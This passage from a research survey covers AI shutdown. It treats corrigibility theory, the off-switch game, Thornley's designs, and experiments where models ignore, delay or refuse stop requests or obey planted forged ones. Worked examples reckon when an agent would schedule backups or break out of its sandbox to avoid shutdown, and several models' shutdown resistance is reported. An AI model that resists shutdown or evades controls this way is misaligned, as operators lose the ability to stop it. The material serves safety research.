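The argument so far treats a model as a calculation from inputs to outputs. Recent experiments suggest that some models can at least occasionally report on the calculation itself.

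In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activations while it read a prompt in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control prompt to get a pattern for "all caps". They added such patterns to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when the researchers used the right layer of the network and the right strength.

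If a model writes about shouting and then reports an injected thought about shouting, it could have inferred the thought from its own reply. The grading instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore require the model to mention noticing the thought before or as it names the concept.

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anything had happened. The researchers found clear signs of detection in its intermediate layers, but these faded in the last few layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent of the injections instead of 0.3 percent, and false reports rose by only 0.6 percent.

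None of this helps a model detect a forced kill. In these experiments the model keeps calculating with altered activations, so later calculations can pick up the alteration. A forced kill alters no activations and leaves no later calculations to detect it. The findings matter more for measures short of a shutdown. If operators change a model's activations to disable a capability or make it more compliant, the model might sometimes notice, and its denial wouldn't prove that it hadn't.

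### Telling a real shutdown from a test

A model that reads a shutdown notice still has to work out whether the notice is real. It may have good reason to suspect a test, because shutdown requests are common in evaluations and rare in everyday work.

Biyani and colleagues measured how much their own material looked like a test by asking two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation, before and after the shutdown exchange.

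| Source of the transcripts | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Standard programming benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Standard command-line benchmark (Terminal-Bench 2) | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Recorded work of real developers (SWE-chat) | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The benchmark transcripts looked like tests from the beginning, but the developers' sessions looked like tests only once the shutdown request arrived, which nearly doubled their suspicion score. Requests near the end of a session raised less suspicion than those near the start, with an average score of 0.74 compared with 0.85, perhaps because the judges had seen more ordinary work by then.

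The scores aren't reliable probabilities. Transcripts of real use in a separate reference set averaged 0.807, so the judges overestimated how often they were looking at a test. Compared with that average, the developers' sessions with a shutdown request look about as genuine as real use. The judges were also not the models under test, which may detect different clues and didn't have to say whether they thought a session was a test.

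Even so, the jump from 0.430 to 0.788 suggests that a genuine notice could make a model less likely to believe its situation is real. Nobody can predict in general how it would then act. It might stop promptly because it thinks an examiner is watching, or carry on because it expects no consequences.

A model won't be able to determine from experience whether it has been terminated. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 trials on seven models, with 9,000 shutdown requests for each, and the weights of all seven survived every request. The trials recorded only how a model replied. A reply of TERMINATE doesn't establish that any process ended, so operators need their own evidence. If records of such trials enter training data, later models will be trained on accounts of thousands of shutdowns after which the same model was back for the next trial.

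### Acting on a prediction

An AI system can respond to its shutdown only before it happens. If it copies itself, hides its work or rushes to finish, it does so because something made a shutdown seem likely. The system's ability to predict a shutdown is therefore what matters for control.

Even a wrong prediction can change a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, hurried to finish near its context limit. In one of the trials by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was told in the request that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop all activity. It treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

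An agent can have reason to take precautions against shutdown without a specific prediction of it. Suppose an agent tries to maximise its score and gets 1,000 points for completing a project, but a shutdown would end the project unless the agent has taken precautions. If no other precaution is in place, one that always works is worth taking when it reduces the agent's score by less than 1,000 times the probability of a shutdown.

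- Scheduling a backup task costs 1 point, so it pays if the chance of a shutdown is above 0.1 percent.
- Breaking out of the sandbox costs 100 points in effort and risk of discovery, so it pays only if the chance is above 10 percent.

Even without notice, the agent might put the chance of a shutdown at 1 percent, because it knows that people shut down AI systems. It would schedule the backup on its first day and not try to escape the sandbox. With the backup in place, escaping would gain it nothing, however likely a shutdown became. But if the operators had removed the backup and blocked new ones, a message that raised the chance to 90 percent would make escaping worthwhile.

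Secrecy can therefore prevent an agent from resisting at the last minute, but not from making easier arrangements long in advance. Operators who keep a shutdown secret still have to search for work that the system delegated or scheduled well before anyone thought of stopping it. Secrecy also denies a system that would have cooperated the chance to finish its work cleanly, and designers have to weigh this when deciding whether to give notice.

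## Designing a system that accepts being shut down

An agent that predicts its own shutdown can act to prevent it, and most goals give it a reason to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot fails if somebody switches it off before it finishes, so disabling the off switch helps it succeed, even though nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Russell applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

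A restrictive harness takes away the agent's means of resisting. Several researchers have instead tried to take away its reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the target, an agent that

- shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button;
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

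Without the last requirement the problem would be easy, since a system that does nothing won't resist.

### Why most goals favour staying on

A common model represents an agent as moving between states and collecting a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is random. Shutdown has the highest reward one time in ten, and in the other nine cases an agent that maximises its long-run average reward stays on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes this argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and objects that they say little about why avoiding shutdown should lead an agent to disempower people. But avoiding shutdown is a problem for a shutdown procedure even if the agent disempowers no one.

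Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to trained agents. They assume that training determines an agent's behaviour only in the situations it encountered during training, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. The new function favours staying on, provided the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. If there are many such states, the functions that favour staying on far outnumber those that favour shutdown.

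Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before, and a model that has learned what theft is probably won't either. A model could likewise learn to honour stop requests in general. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival can help with one of them while hindering its goals overall.

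This seems right about language models, whose behaviour in new situations is plainly not random. But a designer still can't assume that a particular model has learned the right general lesson.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers an agent that can block a shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. Thorstad lists six conditions on the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
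- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It favours a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it finds equally good.
- It plans by working backwards from the choices it expects to make later.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably block the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

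The agent could still be safe if it had no preference either way, but a second result makes this unlikely. That result assumes the agent has complete preferences, so any lack of preference between two options disappears when one of them improves slightly. For example, an agent might be indifferent between a short run that produces 50 reports and a long run that produces 60 sloppier ones. If the long run would produce one more report, the agent would prefer it and have a reason to block the button. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) compares this balance to a knife edge. An agent that discriminates finely enough to be useful will seldom be indifferent between the two runs.

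Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Such an agent violates the sixth condition, because tampering with the button after being asked to stop would defy the person who asked.

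Thornley agrees that a reliable aversion to resisting would be worth having, but doubts that training can instil it, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated facts about what people want. For example, an agent that delays its shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that delays it by doing good work isn't. Thorstad's dog example also doesn't cover what an agent might do before the command. An agent that expects to obey a command has a reason to prevent it, or to schedule a backup before it arrives, so a preference to obey if commanded helps only if the agent also refrains from interfering beforehand.

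### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 to hold the agent on the knife edge artificially. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes their two utility functions, a normal one, *U*ₙ, for the agent's work and another, *U*ₛ, for shutting down properly. A method called utility indifference adds a correction when somebody presses the button:

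value if pressed = *U*ₛ + (expected *U*ₙ if not pressed − expected *U*ₛ if pressed).

Suppose the agent expects 100 points from continuing to work and 5 from shutting down cleanly. Pressing the shutdown button adds a correction of 95, so the agent expects 100 points either way. If the agent's prospects from continuing improve to 200, the correction rises to 195. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the button, and it won't block it if doing so loses even one point.

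But the agent won't give up one point to repair a broken button either. It is indifferent to whether the button works, whereas the original list of desired properties for corrigibility included a tendency to repair safety measures. Holtman also gives a case in which an agent provably meets the formal requirements and is still less corrigible than its designers would like. The method also needs a utility function that designers can edit, and nobody can find one in a language model's weights.

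### Learning from interruptions without avoiding them

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in 2016 how an agent might learn to dodge interruptions during training. Whether it does depends on how the learning algorithm updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ in one term:

- Q-learning: new estimate = reward + discount × value of the *best* next action.
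- SARSA: new estimate = reward + discount × value of the next action *actually taken*.

A hypothetical cleaning robot earns 10 points for cleaning ward A and 6 for ward B. In ward A, nurses interrupt it half the time and send it out with nothing. If we ignore discounting, SARSA averages the two outcomes and values going to ward A at 5, so the robot learns to go to ward B instead. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the ward, which is still 10, so the robot keeps going to ward A. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner with this property safely interruptible. A modified SARSA also has this property if it updates on the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one the nurses imposed.

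Developers often train language models with methods such as PPO, which learn from what the model actually did. If an interrupted attempt earns less, these methods discourage whatever led to the interruption, much as SARSA does. Developers can avoid this by leaving interrupted attempts out of the score, though the model may still infer from general knowledge that interruptions lower its score.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) notes that work on safe interruptibility models interruption as forcing an agent to take a particular action and has no shutdown state. A system can't learn from its own irreversible shutdown, so safe interruptibility is useful only for the pauses and rehearsals that come before it.

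### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent benefits from letting a human switch it off. The agent and the human share a goal, but only the human knows how much a proposed action is worth. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20.

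- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent waits, because the human will stop it only when stopping is better for both of them.

Now suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the agent acts without asking. On average, the agent would gain 0.8 points from the human blocking bad actions but lose 1.9 from the human blocking good ones.

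| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting (human errs 20% of the time) | Waiting beats acting if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 3.2 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 7.9 | 2% |

The agent stops deferring as it becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. But people most need to stop an agent that has learned the wrong goal and is confident in it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves the related result that, if the human is fallible, an agent stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

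They also find a flaw in how companies collect data on human preferences. Raters usually have to pick the better of two answers even when they can't compare the two, so they may choose differently on another day. The agent treats this inconsistency as human error, which gives it less reason to defer.

The game also assumes that the switch works once the human presses it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. When the fallible human presses the switch, the chance that the action was good falls from 95 to 83 percent. Continuing is still worth 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 20, or about 5, so an agent that can ignore the press will ignore it.

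If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −20, the agent would choose to wait (6.6 against 4.5) and would obey the press, because continuing would be worth about −9. Thorstad argues that an emphatic request to stop is strong evidence of a coming catastrophe and should make many agents want to stop. In this example, his argument holds only if the agent believes that a catastrophe is possible and that the person asking is fairly reliable. The argument is weaker still for a permanent shutdown, since a mistaken one also loses all the good the system might have done later.

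### Indifference to the length of the run

Thornley's own design drops the requirement that preferences be complete. It trains the agent to prefer one run over another only if both end in shutdown after the same length of time. For example, the agent picks the better of two 100-step runs, but chooses at random between a 100-step run and a 200-step run, however good either of them is.

Thornley argues that such preferences are ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Numerical scores can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which must have different scores. The agent's preferences are more extreme than this person's, because no matter how much the longer run is improved, the agent never comes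 to prefer it to the shorter one.

Real agents choose between gambles and seldom know exactly how long they will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent compares two gambles with the same possible lengths by adding up how well it would do at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves like someone who is certain they cannot change when they will die.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, its reward for collecting a coin is

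λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant below 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most it could have collected at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses the long run again, and by 1.69 if it chooses the short one. Because it can't remember which it chose, its best strategy is to toss a coin and then play as well as it can.

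Cullen and colleagues tried this on agents that collect coins in a small grid with a button that delays shutdown. They scored how randomly the agents chose between run lengths, from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Ordinary agents scored 0 and the specially trained ones about 0.75. The specially trained agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, perhaps because the randomness kept them from memorising the training grids.

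Their first test on a language model gave a less clear result. They gave the model the option of influencing a human overseer to get a higher score. An ordinarily trained version chose this in 91 percent of cases. The specially trained version chose it in 47 percent, but it might only have learned to choose at random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and faces two possible shutdown times. It can make the later shutdown more likely, but doing so lowers the quality of the speech somewhat.

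| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 4 | 9 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Influence the timing | 3 | 8 | 30% | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score influences the timing of shutdown, while one that ignores the probabilities compares 4 + 9 with 3 + 8 and leaves the timing alone. Training reduced the average probability of influencing the timing from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models. If training had made the models choose at random, both probabilities would have moved towards 0.5.

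Influence was Qwen's most likely answer on 59 percent of the prompts before training and on under 1 percent afterwards. But if the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the trained Qwen would still influence its shutdown about three times in ten.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent that can extend its run to collect a much larger prize will still decide at random whether to do so, and the loss grows with the prize. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best it could have done in the same time, and they acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Thornley replies that the agent would still work effectively in the real world, where it can rarely choose outright how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

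An older objection is that traders can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of swaps until it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it.

Delegated work is a harder problem for an irreversible shutdown. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs can still do better at every length by scheduling a task that continues after it stops. Thornley's condition doesn't by itself rule this out if "length" refers only to the original agent. Designers would have to count everything the agent has delegated as part of the same run.

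### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey a stop command and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disobedience. A finite reward for obedience would not guarantee this, because a larger reward for the task could outweigh it. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and finishing the task is worth 1,001, the agent finishes the task.

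The agent's ranking has to depend on what the human has said, because if obedience meant stopping in all circumstances, the agent would never start. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a ranking that depends on instructions in this way is hard to learn from data on people's preferences.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a longer ranking that puts preserving people's access to the off switch and telling them the truth above the task. Truthfulness is required partly to stop the agent from giving people false reasons to switch it off.

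A strict ranking can also paralyse an uncertain agent. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 percent likely to obey any later command if it follows a plan that finishes the task, and 99.99999 percent likely if it does nothing. It does nothing, because even a tiny gain in obedience outranks the whole task. Designers can avoid this by treating very small differences as ties, but then they have to choose a threshold, and many ignored differences can add up. A strict ranking also makes forged commands more powerful, so the harness has to authenticate a command before the agent sees it.

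### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer makes shutdown the system's main goal. The system does useful work only because it can't yet reach the off switch, or because its operators have promised to switch it off in return. Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards also sought its own termination, but Conitzer intends this goal as a safety device, like a boiler valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

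He proposes placing the system in two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system escape it. A button between the two shuts the system down at once. For example, the developers could put up a public website and tell the system that a single visit to it triggers the shutdown. Once the system can reach the open internet or persuade a person to visit the site, it can achieve its goal of being shut down and has no reason to use that ability for anything else.

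Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers will never build a dangerous system this way if four assumptions hold:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous system, the developers test one whose abilities lie between the two.
3. That system gets out and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

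He calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show where the idea could fail. The fourth, which concerns people, may be the weakest. A company whose product has just switched itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the system no longer shuts itself down in time. Or the system might work well for years, then suddenly reach the button and shut itself down after hospitals have come to depend on it.

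The goal of being shut down is hard to word safely. A system whose only goal is to be off might destroy the world around it to get there. One that also aims to be sure it has stopped might build other systems to confirm this, since it can't confirm it itself. Making the shutdown irreversible adds to the danger, because a system with the goal of staying off forever has a reason to act against anyone who could restart it, including the investigators holding its weights for 90 days. Conitzer's safer version is a system that aims to press the button and thereby stop, with no goal for what happens afterwards.

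### What researchers have tested

Most of these results are proofs or arguments about idealised agents. Cullen and colleagues complain that many of the proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's systems.

| Design | Result for idealised agents | Tests on trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent gains nothing by affecting the button | Not among the proposals Cullen and colleagues list as tested |
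| Safe interruptibility | Some learners reach the same behaviour as without interruptions | Experimental support, according to Cullen and colleagues |
| Off-switch game | The agent defers to a human who never errs | Not among the proposals Cullen and colleagues list as tested |
| Same-length preferences | The best strategy under the reward is random in length and otherwise effective | Works in small grids; roughly halves attempts to influence shutdown in two small language models |
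| Strict priority | Obedience always outweighs the task | None reported by Benavoli and colleagues in proposing it |
| Shutdown as the goal | Safe under Conitzer's four assumptions | None reported by Conitzer |

Cullen and colleagues list only one other tested proposal, Rubi Hudson's from 2025. It trains agents to behave as though they could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so that they have no reason to prevent one, and then to accept the request when it comes. Perez says engineers have made real progress in reducing resistance to shutdown but finds no robust solution.

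An agent that accepts shutdown in testing may meet slightly different conditions in use, and Gunter and colleagues study when it will still accept shutdown there. Suppose that in the test setting, every strategy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, every strategy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, with one exception, which they call playing dead. This can occur when the new setting contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave. Even a very small change can create such a state, and an agent that enters it may never shut down.

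The proof also requires designers to know which reward the agent is pursuing. They don't know this for language models, so Gunter and colleagues can only limit how quickly the probability of shutting down falls as the inputs change.

### Hiding the shutdown or announcing it

Secrecy is still useful because none of these designs is dependable enough to replace it. An agent that sees no chance of a shutdown won't try to prevent one. Some researchers have even considered making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible, which Cullen and colleagues mention among the proposed solutions.

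It is difficult to keep the agent ignorant. Suppose an agent puts the chance of an imminent shutdown at 1 percent, and then one of its credentials stops working. If this is fifty times as likely just before a shutdown as on an ordinary day, the odds of a shutdown rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a chance of about 34 percent. In the earlier example without backups, breaking out of the sandbox was worthwhile above 10 percent. A less capable agent might just report the error and try again. As models get better at drawing such inferences, operators have to hide more of their preparations. A model that discovers the deception may also disbelieve its operators when they tell the truth.

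Thornley's design would have the benefit of the false belief without deceiving the agent. The agent knows that it can affect when it is shut down but acts as if it couldn't.

An agent that knows less isn't necessarily more deferential. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) studies a version of the game in which the human and the agent each know things the other doesn't. It finds that giving either side more information can make the agent defer more often or less often, even though both are rational and share the same goal.

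For example, an agent wants to install a software patch. Only the operator knows whether the data is backed up, and the four cases are equally likely.

| | Backup exists | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tested | +10 | +4 |
| Patch untested | +2 | −20 |

If the agent doesn't know whether anybody has tested the patch, it waits for the operator. The operator, who doesn't know either, allows the installation only if there is a backup, and the average result is 3. If the agent can find out, it installs a tested patch without asking, because the result is positive with or without a backup and the operator might have stopped it. It waits only when the patch is untested. The average result rises to 4, but the operator checks only half the installations.

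Keeping the agent ignorant would restore the operator's check but lose one point. Letting the agent report what it knows is better. If it truthfully tells the operator whether the patch is tested and then waits, the operator can make the right choice in all four cases, and the average is again 4. This depends on the agent's honesty, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to secure by ranking truthfulness above the task. The paper claims that its agents avoid the odd effects of private information altogether.

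Announcing the shutdown would let a cooperative system finish cleanly and list the tasks it has delegated. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how much damage the system could do with the warning. Suppose a clean finish saves $10,000, and 1 system in 1,000 would use the notice to resist. If it could do at most $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, and the operators should announce the shutdown. If it could do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million, and they should not announce it.

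Operators can change that calculation by withdrawing the dangerous permissions before giving notice, leaving only those the system needs to finish its work. The withdrawal may itself alert the system, so operators should do it quickly and give notice immediately afterward.

A company can regularly give notice before routine retirements. An agent that knows this has less reason to read a failed credential as a sign of shutdown, because a failure without notice is usually an ordinary fault. The company also needs the right to stop a dangerous system without warning, although reserving that right removes some of the reassurance.

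## Testing whether models stop when told to

To find out whether its own model will stop, a company has to ask it to stop many times, in varied situations, and count the failures, because this can't be proved from results about idealised agents. A failure, or non-compliance, is any response to a genuine stop request other than stopping, including silently carrying on.

ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues released in October 2026, can turn any recording of an agent at work into a test of whether a model stops when told to, so it doesn't need specially written scenarios.

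### Adding a stop request to recorded work

After reading the cut-off recording and the stop request, the model can use a command to stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check the request's signature. If it checks the signature, it gets the result and replies once more. If it ignores the request and issues another command for its task, the software records the command but doesn't run it.

The request came in six versions: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a notice that a production failure required the computing resources, a signal from a scheduler, a cancellation by the team that wanted the work, and a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget. Each of the seven models received every version at ten points in each of 150 recordings, 50 from each of three sources, for a total of 63,000 trials.

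The signature check makes a refusal easier to interpret, because without it an agent that refuses may be resisting shutdown or may reasonably suspect that the request is forged. In ShutdownMod, a program outside the agent's reach signs each request with a private key. The signature covers the task's identifier and the time, so nobody can reuse it to stop another task. The agent's instructions include a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the trusted operator's key, and the check reports whether the signature matches that key.

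### How often the models carried on

Biyani and colleagues report non-compliance rates of 0.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent on developers' sessions from SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
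| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or garbled ones. Such replies aren't resistance, but the model still didn't stop, and counting them as failures raises the rates to 3.2, 9.7 and 3.3 percent.

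Non-compliance also varied with the reason given in the request and with its timing. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 27.5 percent when the reason given was a production failure and 2.3 percent when it was a cancelled task. Qwen's rate on the same benchmark fell from 21.6 percent for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9 percent for those near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent.

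A test that words the stop order only one way can miss a serious weakness. In a side experiment without the signature check, Fable 5 obeyed a plain stop order in all 50 SWE-bench tasks. But it failed to stop in 70 percent of the Terminal-Bench runs that used the token-budget warning, also without the check.

### Removing the signature check

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests on both benchmarks as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature. On Terminal-Bench, reported non-compliance rose from 0 to 23 percent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen. These figures aren't quite comparable, because empty and garbled replies counted as failures in the plain-text runs but not in the main runs. The table counts every reply other than a stop in both columns.

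| Model | Failed to stop, with the check | Failed to stop, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably with the check available. DeepSeek did much worse. A fifth of its replies contained no decision, so it may have had trouble with the strict reply format.

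Part of the improvement may come from telling a model in advance that a trusted operator exists and may stop it, rather than from the check itself. GPT-5.6 Sol used the check in only 7 percent of its Terminal-Bench trials, yet it too stopped more often when the check was available.

Without the check, 77 percent of failures on the benchmarks contained no refusal or request for delay. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these failures, so operators should also look for further commands from the agent.

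### Why models carry on

A separate model labelled the reasons the agents gave for not complying in the main runs. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39 percent of non-compliant replies). On SWE-chat, the most common was that the task took priority (26 percent). On SWE-bench, 52 percent of non-compliant replies gave no reason. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but the labels suggest several different problems.

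Doubt about the sender is the easiest cause of non-compliance to fix. Most of the replies that doubted the sender on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which seldom ran the check in those cases. On that benchmark, Qwen failed to comply 29 percent of the time without confirmation and 2 percent of the time with it. Qwen chose when to check, so this difference doesn't prove that checking made it comply. But a harness could easily run the check every time and show the model the result.

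Some agents refused even after the check had confirmed the request. On SWE-chat, models failed to comply in about 1.1 percent of the trials with a confirmation and 2.0 percent of the others. Trials with a confirmation still produced 61 percent of the non-compliant replies because they made up 74 percent of all trials. Better signatures won't prevent the failures that followed a confirmation, since those agents already had proof. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

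A few failures look more like mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the agent agreed to stop but used the delay command instead.

Researchers earlier disagreed about whether models resist shutdown to preserve themselves or because their instructions conflict. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, reports experiments from 2025 in which several of thirteen models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and found that it stopped resisting once the prompt prioritized complying with shutdown over the task.

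This supports the second explanation, at least for that model. It also suggests a simple improvement to ShutdownMod, whose instructions list delaying and refusing as available commands but don't state that stopping takes priority over the task. Adding that statement might reduce non-compliance. A company should include it in its own agents' instructions anyway.

### Stopping for an impostor

Obeying every stop request is also a failure, because anyone who can get text in front of such an agent can stop it.

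Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting the overseer's emergency halt request in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents that stopped in response to a planted request made a mistake. The table compares these trials with genuine requests in the same words, about 50 for each model. Neither the planted nor the genuine requests had a signature.

| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine request | Stopped for a planted one |
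|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18% | 0 of 32 |

The two models that were hardest to fool were also the only ones that disobeyed genuine requests. If an agent can't distinguish forged requests from genuine ones, it must stop equally often for both. If it stops 90 percent of the time, it disobeys 10 percent of genuine requests and obeys 90 percent of forged ones. Making it more suspicious reduces the share of forged requests it obeys but increases the share of genuine requests it disobeys, and the two shares always add up to 100 percent.

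All seven models did better than that, so they must have used some clue, probably where the text appeared. The software added genuine requests to the end of the terminal's output, whereas the planted ones were inside the data. A forger who could write to the end of the output would remove that clue. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, attributes the underlying weakness to how language models work, because they receive instructions and data as the same stream of tokens.

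A forger can't copy a signature, but the signature helps only if somebody checks it. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in at least 98 percent of the main trials in every setting but checked the signature in no more than 23 percent. Every request in those trials included a line saying that the operator had signed it, which a forger could easily write too. The study included forgeries only in runs without the signature check, so it doesn't establish how many the models would have caught with it. This is another reason for the harness to authenticate requests before the agent sees them.

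*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name. They were on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display name but not their account number. The stranger first tried the owner's name in a channel they had already used, and the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused. The stranger then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name.

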